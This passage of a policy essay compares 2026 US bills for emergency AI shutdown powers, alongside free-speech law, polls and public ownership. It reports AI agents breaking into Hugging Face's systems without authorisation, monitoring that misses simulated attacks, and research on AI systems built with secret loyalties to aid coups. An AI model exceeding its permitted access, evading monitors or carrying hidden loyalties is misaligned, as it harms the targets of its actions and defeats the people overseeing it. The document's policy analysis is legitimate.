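The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, has a much more carefully designed emergency power. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to help with a weapon in a way that is not publicly available, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

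An order can come in two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company has met them. These rules supply almost everything the June letter lacked.

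A company could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, Commerce would have the burden of proof and would have to hand over all the information it had relied on. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of each order and its basis within three days. If Lutnick had used this power on June 12, Congress would have known his reasons by June 15, but members were still asking for them on June 18.

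The act's weak point is judicial review. No court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. An order on June 12 could have lasted until July 27 without a judge looking at the evidence. The government could therefore have lawfully repeated the 18-day shutdown under the act and ended it before the company had any right to an ordinary court case. The surveillance court gets its application within seven days, and the sponsors give no obvious reason why an AI company should wait six times as long. A federal district court in Washington can set aside a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and must decide quickly.

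The act's most original provision makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop an action that bypassed it. Whether this would block another letter like Lutnick's depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick cited the risk of military-intelligence use by foreign countries. A future secretary could give the same reason without mentioning catastrophe and argue that the provision did not apply. A judge might reject that argument, since the provision also covers actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, but would need evidence of the official's real motives.

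The act could also come to cover too few models. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and an official could raise that threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, some of the most dangerous ones could fall outside the law. Mark Warner's U.S. Senate bill of July 2026, which would create an AI risk board, avoids this by defining a frontier model by what it can do. Under that definition, however, a company can't know whether it is covered until somebody has tested its model.

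The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, so it could apply to an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face case. Officials would still have to find a risk of harm on a very large scale. After the incident, one of the act's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, August 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

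The act would also require the largest developers to hire a private verification organisation to assess their safety practices. The organisation would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Such reports could give officials better evidence than a phone call from a competitor. But the developers choose and retain these organisations, which renews the worry about capture. The act requires the organisations to show independence from the industry and has government auditors report on the market every year. Rasser would go further and fund his agency only from the public budget.

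Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would make the government's review of new models mandatory. According to MeriTalk, developers would give the NSA access before they first released a model or after they substantially modified one. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal takes a similar approach and sets fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without meeting the bill's requirements. These bills might catch a problem before anyone depends on the model, but they do much less about a flaw that somebody finds two days after the launch.

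| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power? | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce | The NSA, under rules written by Commerce |
| What must officials show? | One of four kinds of incident has already happened | An imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Nothing to start a review, which every covered model must go through |
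| Whom must they tell? | The company, which tells its users; Congress, with no deadline | The company, with reasons; four committees within 3 days; the public, for final orders | The company, through recommendations |
| Who can review or end it? | Homeland Security within 5 days of a request; an appeals court; no expiry date | Commerce at a hearing; a court for final orders only; expiry after 45 or 90 days | The review ends after 30 days, or 60 with an extension |
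| What if officials are wrong or late? | No compensation | They must lift the order once the risk has passed; no compensation | The developer may release the model if they miss the deadline |

The American AI Security Act has the simplest rule for official delay, which is that it works in the company's favour. That is reasonable for a new product, but an understaffed NSA could run out of time and let a dangerous model through. None of the three bills provides compensation to a company or its customers for a mistaken order. All three might also have to survive a veto in the new Congress (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

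### California's earlier attempt

California's legislature passed a shutdown bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to completely shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing in part that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The Kill Switch Act uses the same $100 million figure, so his objection applies to it too.

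California then passed SB 53 in 2025, which requires developers to disclose their safety practices but doesn't give anyone the power to shut down a system. Newsom returned to the earlier idea in September 2026, when he asked his expert panel for advice on an independently verified shutoff, but the request did not change the law.

The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists California's SB 53 among the laws the act targets. Under the act, California could probably still require developers to build a shutoff, which falls outside those areas, but it probably could not require an independent organisation to check that the shutoff works. Amodei instead wants a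 federal minimum that states can exceed.

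## The case against a government shutdown power

Opponents of a government shutdown power object to officials deciding when to switch off a developer's model, and they do not think better drafting would fix this. Most accept that a developer may sometimes have to switch off its own model, and some would require every developer to keep a working switch. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the general case against the power in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and thinks officials would be more likely to misuse it or cause problems nobody had anticipated.

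### Kennedy's bill and Paul's objection

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. According to the Turkish news site Anews, it would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down, but the developer, not the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy's worst case is a model that keeps improving itself until people can no longer control it.

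On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids the usual debate but lets any one senator block a bill. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. Paul said Congress should understand the technology before imposing a broad requirement that might affect search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". The next day he told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause more delay.

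Congress could easily deal with Paul's example by applying the duty only to the developers of very expensive models. A firm selling prescription software built on one of those models would then not need its own switch. His complaint about procedure is stronger, since a bill that passes by unanimous consent may never get a hearing on how the switch would work. But Congress has had time for hearings. Fox News reports that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, gathered lawmakers and technology executives three years earlier to plan AI legislation, and Congress has added no guardrails since.

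Kennedy admitted that his bill was imperfect but argued that lawmakers would otherwise never deal with the issue, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. The day before, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators of both parties expected no AI bill to move. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on September 24.

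Kennedy's bill would not create a government shutdown power, so officials could not misuse one for political ends. But it would still require the switch, which makes the other objections harder to avoid.

### Political use and private pressure

Klaassen and Frazier consider it dangerous that lawmakers have not settled who would use a kill switch, on what, and when. Public opinion adds to the danger. They cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. With the public this worried, officials have more to fear from acting too late than too soon, so if the law is vague about when to order a shutdown, they are likely to order too many.

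The AI Kill Switch Act has several vague triggers, including even trivial concealment from a monitor. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, a commentary by a critic of the bill, argues that the cybersecurity agency would have far too much discretion over what counts as a frontier risk, and that a company's revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous its agents are. Under the bill, public-records laws would not cover the nonpublic information that companies submit, so reporters could not use those laws to get the evidence behind an order.

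Officials may be able to win concessions from a company without issuing an order. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, describes how this could happen under a mandatory review of models before release, which the White House was reportedly considering that May. If a company needs the government's approval before it can earn revenue from a model, the government can ask for something in return. It might start by asking for safeguards against cyberattacks, and a later administration might ask the company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel points to China, where regulators began with a light registration scheme and later withheld approval from models that did not fit "core socialist values". The comparison is better read as a warning than as a prediction, because American companies can turn to the courts and a free press.

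A shutdown power does give the government leverage over companies. Anthropic made promises about future models while its products were offline, and Kessler pointed to the same leverage at the July hearing. Parrack (2026) argues in *Anthropic v. DoW is a wakeup call* that the Pentagon had already used a security label to punish the company for refusing its contract terms. A threat is also harder to review than an order, because a company that gives in has no order to appeal and may prefer to keep quiet.

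Supporters of a narrow statute can reply that all this happened without one. Officials had leverage because export law was vague, set no deadlines and allowed little judicial review. A law with a short list of triggers, an expiry date and a duty to publish reasons would make a threat less frightening, because the company would be able to predict what officials could do next.

That reply works only if the new law replaces the old power. The FRONTIER Act tries to make its procedure the only one for catastrophic risks, while the Kill Switch Act would leave export law as it is and give a second department its own power. Opponents are right that a bill like the Kill Switch Act would add to the government's leverage. They are less convincing if they want Congress to do nothing, because officials would keep the leverage they already have.

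Loesel prefers voluntary testing. He cites a proposal by Frazier and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, for laboratories to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models with significantly new abilities a few weeks before release. That could find many problems early, but it would not settle a dispute like the one in June, when the company and the government disagreed after the launch about how serious a flaw was.

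### The switch as a target

Security critics worry that others might use the shutdown mechanism. CyberScoop's commentary compares it to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while preserving government access. In 1994 researchers found a serious flaw that let others exploit that access. The commentary argues that a mandatory kill switch would likewise build a point of failure into systems that banks, power grids and water companies are beginning to depend on. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attacks the idea even more strongly, as its title suggests.

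The comparison with the Clipper Chip has limits, as CyberScoop's commentary acknowledges. Breaking the chip could let someone read private messages, whereas an attacker who took over a kill switch could make a service unavailable. That would still be serious, because a hostile state might want to switch off the model its target's security staff are using just before an attack.

But a developer can already shut down its own models. On June 12 Anthropic took both models offline within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, although no law required it to have a shutdown switch. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the Act the company would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers. The bill contains nothing like the Clipper backdoor, which gave the government access without the user's cooperation.

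The risk therefore depends on how officials turn the requirement into technical rules. If a company can comply with the controls its engineers already use, attackers gain little. A standard mechanism that every company had to install would be more dangerous because one flaw could affect them all. A chip that stopped working without regular permission from the authorities would also be more dangerous. Even a simple arrangement needs protection against forged orders. For example, the rules could require the company to confirm an order through a second channel and have two employees approve the shutdown.

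Attackers could still cause a shutdown if the decision were left with companies. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An attacker who could set off a false alarm in such a system would not need to forge anything from the government.

Thierer also worries about security because he expects companies to treat a federal requirement as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and stop there, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This does happen with regulation. However, Rep. Ted Lieu's office notes in a statement that no law now guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down, so a company that does only what the law requires may not have that ability today.

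### What an order can reach

An order works through whoever controls the computers, so its effect depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | What a US order can do | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's hosted service | Make the developer refuse requests from one account, a group of users or everyone | Answers and code that users have already saved |
| A cloud reseller, such as Amazon or Microsoft | Make the developer or the reseller remove the model from the platform | Other companies' models on the same platform |
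| A customer's own servers | Make the developer end support and updates, or make the customer turn off its copy | The copy, until the customer cooperates |
| A published open-weight model | Make the publisher remove the download and close its own hosted version | Every copy that somebody has already downloaded |
| A foreign company's servers | Restrict American firms' dealings with that company | The model, for most users abroad |

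Control over a model weakens sharply once a copy is on a customer's own servers. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that a remote shutdown then requires access to the customer's machines, and that the customer may be able to disable the shutdown mechanism. Once a model is published, nobody has a list of the machines running it. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro, in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, that AI now runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

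The Kill Switch Act has mostly the same limits, since it covers only companies that sell access to a model on a large scale. A large cloud reseller could qualify, and officials could then send it an order directly. A bank that ran a copy only for its own staff would not qualify. The publisher of an open-weight model would qualify only if it also sold hosted access on a large scale, and an order could then close that service while leaving downloaded copies in use.

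Foreign models are the hardest case for a shutdown power. "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems", Thierer says, and he fears that the bill would burden American developers while their rivals carried on. The Reason article compares AI with commercial drones, and blames years of American approvals and paperwork for China's dominance of the drone market. The comparison fits mandatory reviews before release better than it fits an emergency power, because drone companies needed approval before they could fly at all, while a shutdown order applies after something has gone wrong.

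Anthropic's own tests support the objection about reach. A Chinese model found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, so an attacker who lost access to Fable on June 12 could have used the Chinese model to find them.

Lieu answers that the trouble has come from hosted models. He says in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that "advanced closed-weight models are already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies. The models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which could stop them once it knew they were responsible. A shutdown order can also be useful without removing an ability from the world. If only one hosted model can do something dangerous, shutting it down for a month gives hospitals and software companies that time to fix their systems.

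Officials should have to compare a model with what is already available before shutting it down. If a published model can do the same thing, a shutdown mainly hurts the company's customers. Frequent shutdowns would also weaken the power, because businesses worried about losing a hosted model have good reason to download one that nobody can switch off or to buy from another country. A CyberScoop commentary questions whether any foreign government would want American agents that come with a remote kill switch.

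### The cost to people who depend on the model

Thousands of organisations may build a hosted model into their work without telling the developer what would break if it stopped. In June, Anthropic's customers discovered these dependencies all at once and without warning. Project Glasswing's partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. Any serious flaws it would have found in their software stayed unpatched for longer, while attackers could keep looking for them with other tools.

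Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt work overnight and cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione, who runs the password-management company Keeper Security, expects smaller firms to suffer most because they tend to depend on the same few models, while large firms can afford to use several.

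Suppose a hospital uses software that sends patients' notes to a frontier model, which summarises them and flags drugs that should not be taken together. When the model goes offline, each request returns an error. Staff can still read the notes themselves, but this takes longer, and somebody has to notice that the warnings have stopped. If the software shows an empty box where a warning would have been, a tired doctor could assume the drugs are safe.

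Falling back on an older model can prevent much of this. If the software company has prepared, it may be able to redirect requests to the earlier version within minutes. It needs to have tested the older model on the same task, because that model may format its answers differently or miss more interactions. An older model will probably summarise notes and draft letters well enough, but it will help less with work that the new one first made possible, such as finding very obscure software flaws.

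Whether customers have a fallback also depends on what the order covers. Lutnick's June letter named two models, so it did not cover Anthropic's older ones. If officials ordered a company to stop all its models, customers would need another supplier. Cutting power to a data centre would stop everything running there.

If officials shut down a model because it behaves erratically, moving customers to a stable older version solves the problem with little disruption. But if they shut it down because of what people can do with it, an older model with the same ability gives attackers a fallback too. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 could reproduce Fable's one working exploit, so both defenders and attackers could have kept doing that work with Haiku.

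The Kill Switch Act only partly addresses the harm a shutdown could do to those who rely on an AI system. Homeland Security would have to consider fallback plans and disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its rules on what switches companies must have. But under the US House text, an order to use those switches must be proportionate only to the incident, so the Secretary would not have to weigh the harm to a hospital that loses the service. Congress could add that requirement in one sentence.

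Supporters of the bill argue that a reliable off switch would help business. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", says Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, in the statement from Lieu's office. Barlet partly agrees, since he thinks companies invest more readily when they know the rules. Customers need a fallback anyway, because hosted services break down and developers retire old models. These are good reasons to make shutdowns predictable, but they would not have helped anybody who lost Fable without notice on a Friday night.

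### Free speech

Thierer also objects on constitutional grounds. He says talk of a mandatory kill switch for any communications technology should alarm people, because the power would be "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abused it. In 2010, concern about free speech helped to defeat a proposal for an emergency switch for the internet. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government interference, and people use AI models to write articles, political leaflets and code.

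It is unsettled how much of an AI model free speech law protects. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but probably not its weights. They also expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, but not to give the model speech rights of its own. They concede this much protection even though they want the government to restrict dangerous models.

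Mark and Scher rely partly on *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a 1990s case about an earlier export control. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle and needed a government licence to publish it. A district court held that his source code was speech. The appeals court agreed in 1999, but limited its ruling to source code, which people can read. Weights are even harder to read than ordinary object code, so a court might leave them unprotected. The appeals court also objected to the licensing rules because they gave officials wide discretion and gave applicants no prompt review by a judge. Mark and Scher note that the case is not binding precedent, but the same criticism would apply to the June letter.

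American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher think classifying AI research would face the hardest test, under which the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They treat limits on releasing a model or on hosted access as an administrative prior restraint, which courts are more willing to accept if the procedure is fair.

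The Supreme Court described a fair procedure for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor must prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect the film. Any ban before a judge rules must last only a short, fixed time, within which the censor must either allow the film or go to court. The court must then decide promptly.

Neither the June letter nor the two main shutdown bills would meet this test if courts applied it in full. Lutnick set no time limit and left Anthropic to apply for a licence. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would have to bring the case, and the judges would have no deadline to decide it. The FRONTIER Act is better, but it allows 45 days without ordinary court review, which is hard to call short. A law that copied the emergency wiretap rules, which require an application to a judge within seven days, would come much closer to meeting the test.

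Courts may well require less. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit rule unrelated to what people say does not need all the *Freedman* safeguards, though it still needs clear standards and a real chance of court review. An order to stop a model from breaking into hospital networks has nothing to do with anyone's opinions, but an order against a model that gives "misleading" answers about an election plainly does. Free speech is therefore a stronger argument for limiting the power to a closed list of dangers, with prompt review by a judge, than for having no power at all.

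### When the company will not act

Opponents would rely on the developers' own controls, which are improving, backed by ordinary law. Axios reports that, since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has used an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent appears to behave dangerously. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. No government order could have arrived that early, because nobody outside the company knew there was anything to stop.

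These monitoring systems still miss a lot. When Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times, the monitoring caught only eight every time and never caught half of them. Customers are often unprepared too. In a survey by Kiteworks, a software company that sells security products, 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an AI agent in real time, according to ITPro.

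A more basic problem arises when a company knows about a possible danger but does not want to shut down its model. It may think the evidence is weak, as Anthropic did in June, or fear losing customers to a competitor while the model is offline. Kennedy's bill would ensure that the company had a switch but would not require the company to use it. CyberScoop's commentary proposes mandatory adversarial testing, stronger security requirements and clear liability, which would give companies better reasons to act. But liability applies mainly after the damage is done, and it may not do much to deter a company that expects to win the argument or to go bankrupt anyway.

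Somebody could ask an ordinary court for an injunction, which would put the decision before a judge. But they would need a legal claim, evidence and enough time, and the company has most of the evidence. The company's executives decide what happens if the court refuses, or during the week it might take to rule. They answer to their shareholders and, less directly, to their customers, but not to the other people the model may be harming.

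## The case for public control of the infrastructure itself

Company executives also make most of the decisions that come before a shutdown, such as what to train, where to put the data centres and who gets access first. An official with the power to shut down a system can only reject the result. Supporters of public control want the public to have a say in those earlier decisions, partly because they doubt that companies will restrain themselves. Common Dreams quotes William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat who won a House seat in November, as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic will not slow down while they compete for market share, and that only the federal government can intervene.

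### Ownership, shares and public computing

Public ownership could range from a few government data centres to a single national developer. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses the most ambitious version, the "AGI Manhattan Project" proposed by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual work. Under his plan, the government would bar private companies from working on such systems and spend trillions of dollars developing its own.

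An equity stake is a much less ambitious option, in which the state buys shares in a company, sometimes with voting rights. When the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The deal gives taxpayers a share of any profits but almost no say in what the company builds.

Governments can also run computing infrastructure for others to use. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers access to computing power, and California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. Such a cluster lets people outside Anthropic and OpenAI train their own models and test published ones, though it gives nobody control over those companies.

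### A pause written by Congress

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

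Although the ban is aimed at future technology, it might cover some existing models, depending on how its criteria for superintelligence combine. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria, such as the ability to speed up AI research or get into secured systems without permission. OpenAI's agents did the latter in July. If existing models do qualify, the ban could shut down current products without any official having to show an emergency, because it covers deployment as well as development.

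The pause would end only when the new department was ready, so slow officials would prolong it. In March, Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) had proposed stopping the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Elected legislators would then decide when the moratorium ended, but it could last indefinitely if Congress deadlocked. Meanwhile, companies could keep training models in the data centres they already had.

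Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, supported the moratorium by citing AI executives who had said they would welcome a slowdown. But Amodei's support depended on other countries slowing down too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted other countries and companies to pause. An American moratorium alone would meet neither condition.

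Winter and Bullock oppose a moratorium partly because research would continue in authoritarian states. They want governments to spend heavily on expertise and legal authority now, and regulate only when the need is clear. In April, they also thought a moratorium had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. The new majority in Congress improves the odds somewhat, but President Trump still opposes a slowdown.

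### Local control over data centres

Towns have gone further than Congress. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). More than half began as citizens' initiatives, Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard approved bans with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

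Many of the measures were milder. The most common approach was to cap a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some limits last only 180 days. Campaigners lost only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, over a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large projects rather than a ban.

These votes give residents real power over a building but very little over AI. They concern electricity, water, noise and land rather than what the computers are used for, and a company that one town turns away can build in another. State law often protects projects already approved. National Law Review cites early market commentary that working data centres are becoming more valuable as new ones get harder to build. Local limits could therefore help the companies that already control the most computing power.

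### What voters have agreed to

The firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, and asked about pausing AI development. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48 per cent said AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 22 per cent didn't know. The reported options did not include slowing development without pausing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same week, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

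Survey results can change completely depending on which alternatives people are offered. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a survey by a group that favours AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about several pairs of policies on June 10 and 11. The "ban" policy would temporarily make it illegal to build AI more powerful than any that already existed. The "guardrails" policy would require companies to guard against extreme risks, such as bioweapons and loss of human control.

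| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or guardrails | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation or a ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| A ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Most voters prefer a ban to no regulation, but most also prefer something milder than a ban, so both supporters and opponents of a ban can truthfully cite a majority.

The same survey, which ended the day before Lutnick's letter, is probably the source of the 86 per cent figure that Lieu's office cited for the Kill Switch Act. Voters agreed with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems."

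Voters disagree about who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and only 11 per cent the president. Overseeing AI is broader than shutting down a model, but these answers offer little support for leaving the shutdown decision to a cabinet secretary. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

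The November exit poll is harder to interpret. NBC found that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. News reports gave neither the sample size nor the full question. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, see an apparent mandate to address AI policy but think its shape is still unclear. The question also combined AI and data centres, which Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats as distinct subjects. The 56 per cent could therefore include both voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of extinction.

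AI also came last among 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). The same voters thought the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. The poll was for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against, so its wording may have favoured that answer.

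Together, the polls are good evidence that voters want limits on AI companies and would accept a working off switch. The ballot measures are also evidence of demand for local control, but they did not concern switching off models. Neither shows that voters consent to secret orders, to a particular official holding the power, or to losing a service for 18 days.

### Private infrastructure under public rules

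Voters could get more say without the government buying anything. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, came out ten days before the June shutdown. The company agreed that democratic processes, rather than any single laboratory, should decide the pace of AI development. It proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the most capable models before release. Large developers would also have to undergo yearly independent audits, protect their unreleased weights and report serious incidents, or face penalties.

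But the center could only recommend changes. It could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then make its own decision. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Under these rules, the public would probably have learned more about Fable's safeguards than it did in June, but Anthropic would still have made the final decision. The blueprint gives a democratic government no way to slow development it thinks is too fast, other than passing another law. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that arrangement, though a center without blocking powers would also be harder for an official with a grudge to misuse.

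Governments can regulate privately owned infrastructure more strictly than this. In many American states, a private electricity company needs a public commission's permission to build a large power plant, and the commission also regulates its prices. Amodei's November plan would similarly let regulators block a training run in a privately owned data centre. To have a say in what companies build, the public needs someone who can refuse permission beforehand, whether or not the state owns the data centre.

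### A government that keeps the best systems for itself

Public ownership creates another danger, because a government that controls the leading AI systems could use them to stay in power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power has usually required many people's cooperation, and soldiers or officials can refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could remove that obstacle in three ways:

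- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally.
- The people in charge of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty. A military robot might pass its security tests and later take part in a coup.
- A small group could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning, and use them before anyone else could respond.

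This argument is about future systems rather than past coups. It depends on AI becoming good enough to replace the people who might refuse to take part, and on one group having a large enough lead that nobody else could stop it. Company executives could attempt some of this too, so private ownership doesn't guarantee safety. But a president already commands the army, which a chief executive with exclusive access would still have to deal with.

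Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of the most advanced systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, which a single national project would make impossible.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends seven safeguards in case a government centralises AI development, but takes no position on whether it should. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or giving a system more permissions. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and employees could raise concerns anonymously through a representative. Internal auditors and a separate risk team would check the managers' work, and the project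 would prepare plans for emergencies, including an internal power grab. The other safeguards are limits on using AI to automate the project's own research, and research into verifying international agreements.

These measures seem better suited to preventing accidents than to stopping a president. Hastings-Woodhouse would send reports of dangerous abilities to the board, selected executive branch officials, and the project's own audit and risk teams, but not to Congress or the courts. If the president could also dismiss the board, its legal authority would provide little protection against presidential abuse, when it would be most needed.

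Secrecy could make this worse. Leicht suggests stronger protection for whistleblowers and an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines accidents and can demand evidence but does not regulate. That would give Congress a source of facts outside the agencies it supervises.

### Making a company serve the government

A government can also get exclusive access without owning anything, if it can make a company work for it and stop the company from serving others. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might be able to do this under the Defense Production Act, which officials threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026. She adds that whether this would work in practice is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

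A power to compel service therefore needs at least as much supervision as a shutdown power. Users notice immediately when a shutdown takes a model away from them. Compelled service gives the government an ability that others may lack, and the government can do so secretly. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance had an effect only because the company was able to refuse. The government can also use the two powers together. From June 26 to June 30, approved institutions, including government agencies, could use Mythos 5 while the public had neither of the restricted models. Anthropic wanted to restore access, so this was not compelled service, but the result was similar.

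Governments have good reason to hold some power of this kind, since they should not have to depend entirely on a chief executive's goodwill in a war or an epidemic. But a law that limited only orders to stop a model would leave officials free to demand that it be used for surveillance or to influence an election. Congress could require a stated purpose, an end date and a judge's approval, and forbid those two uses.

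### When ownership helps

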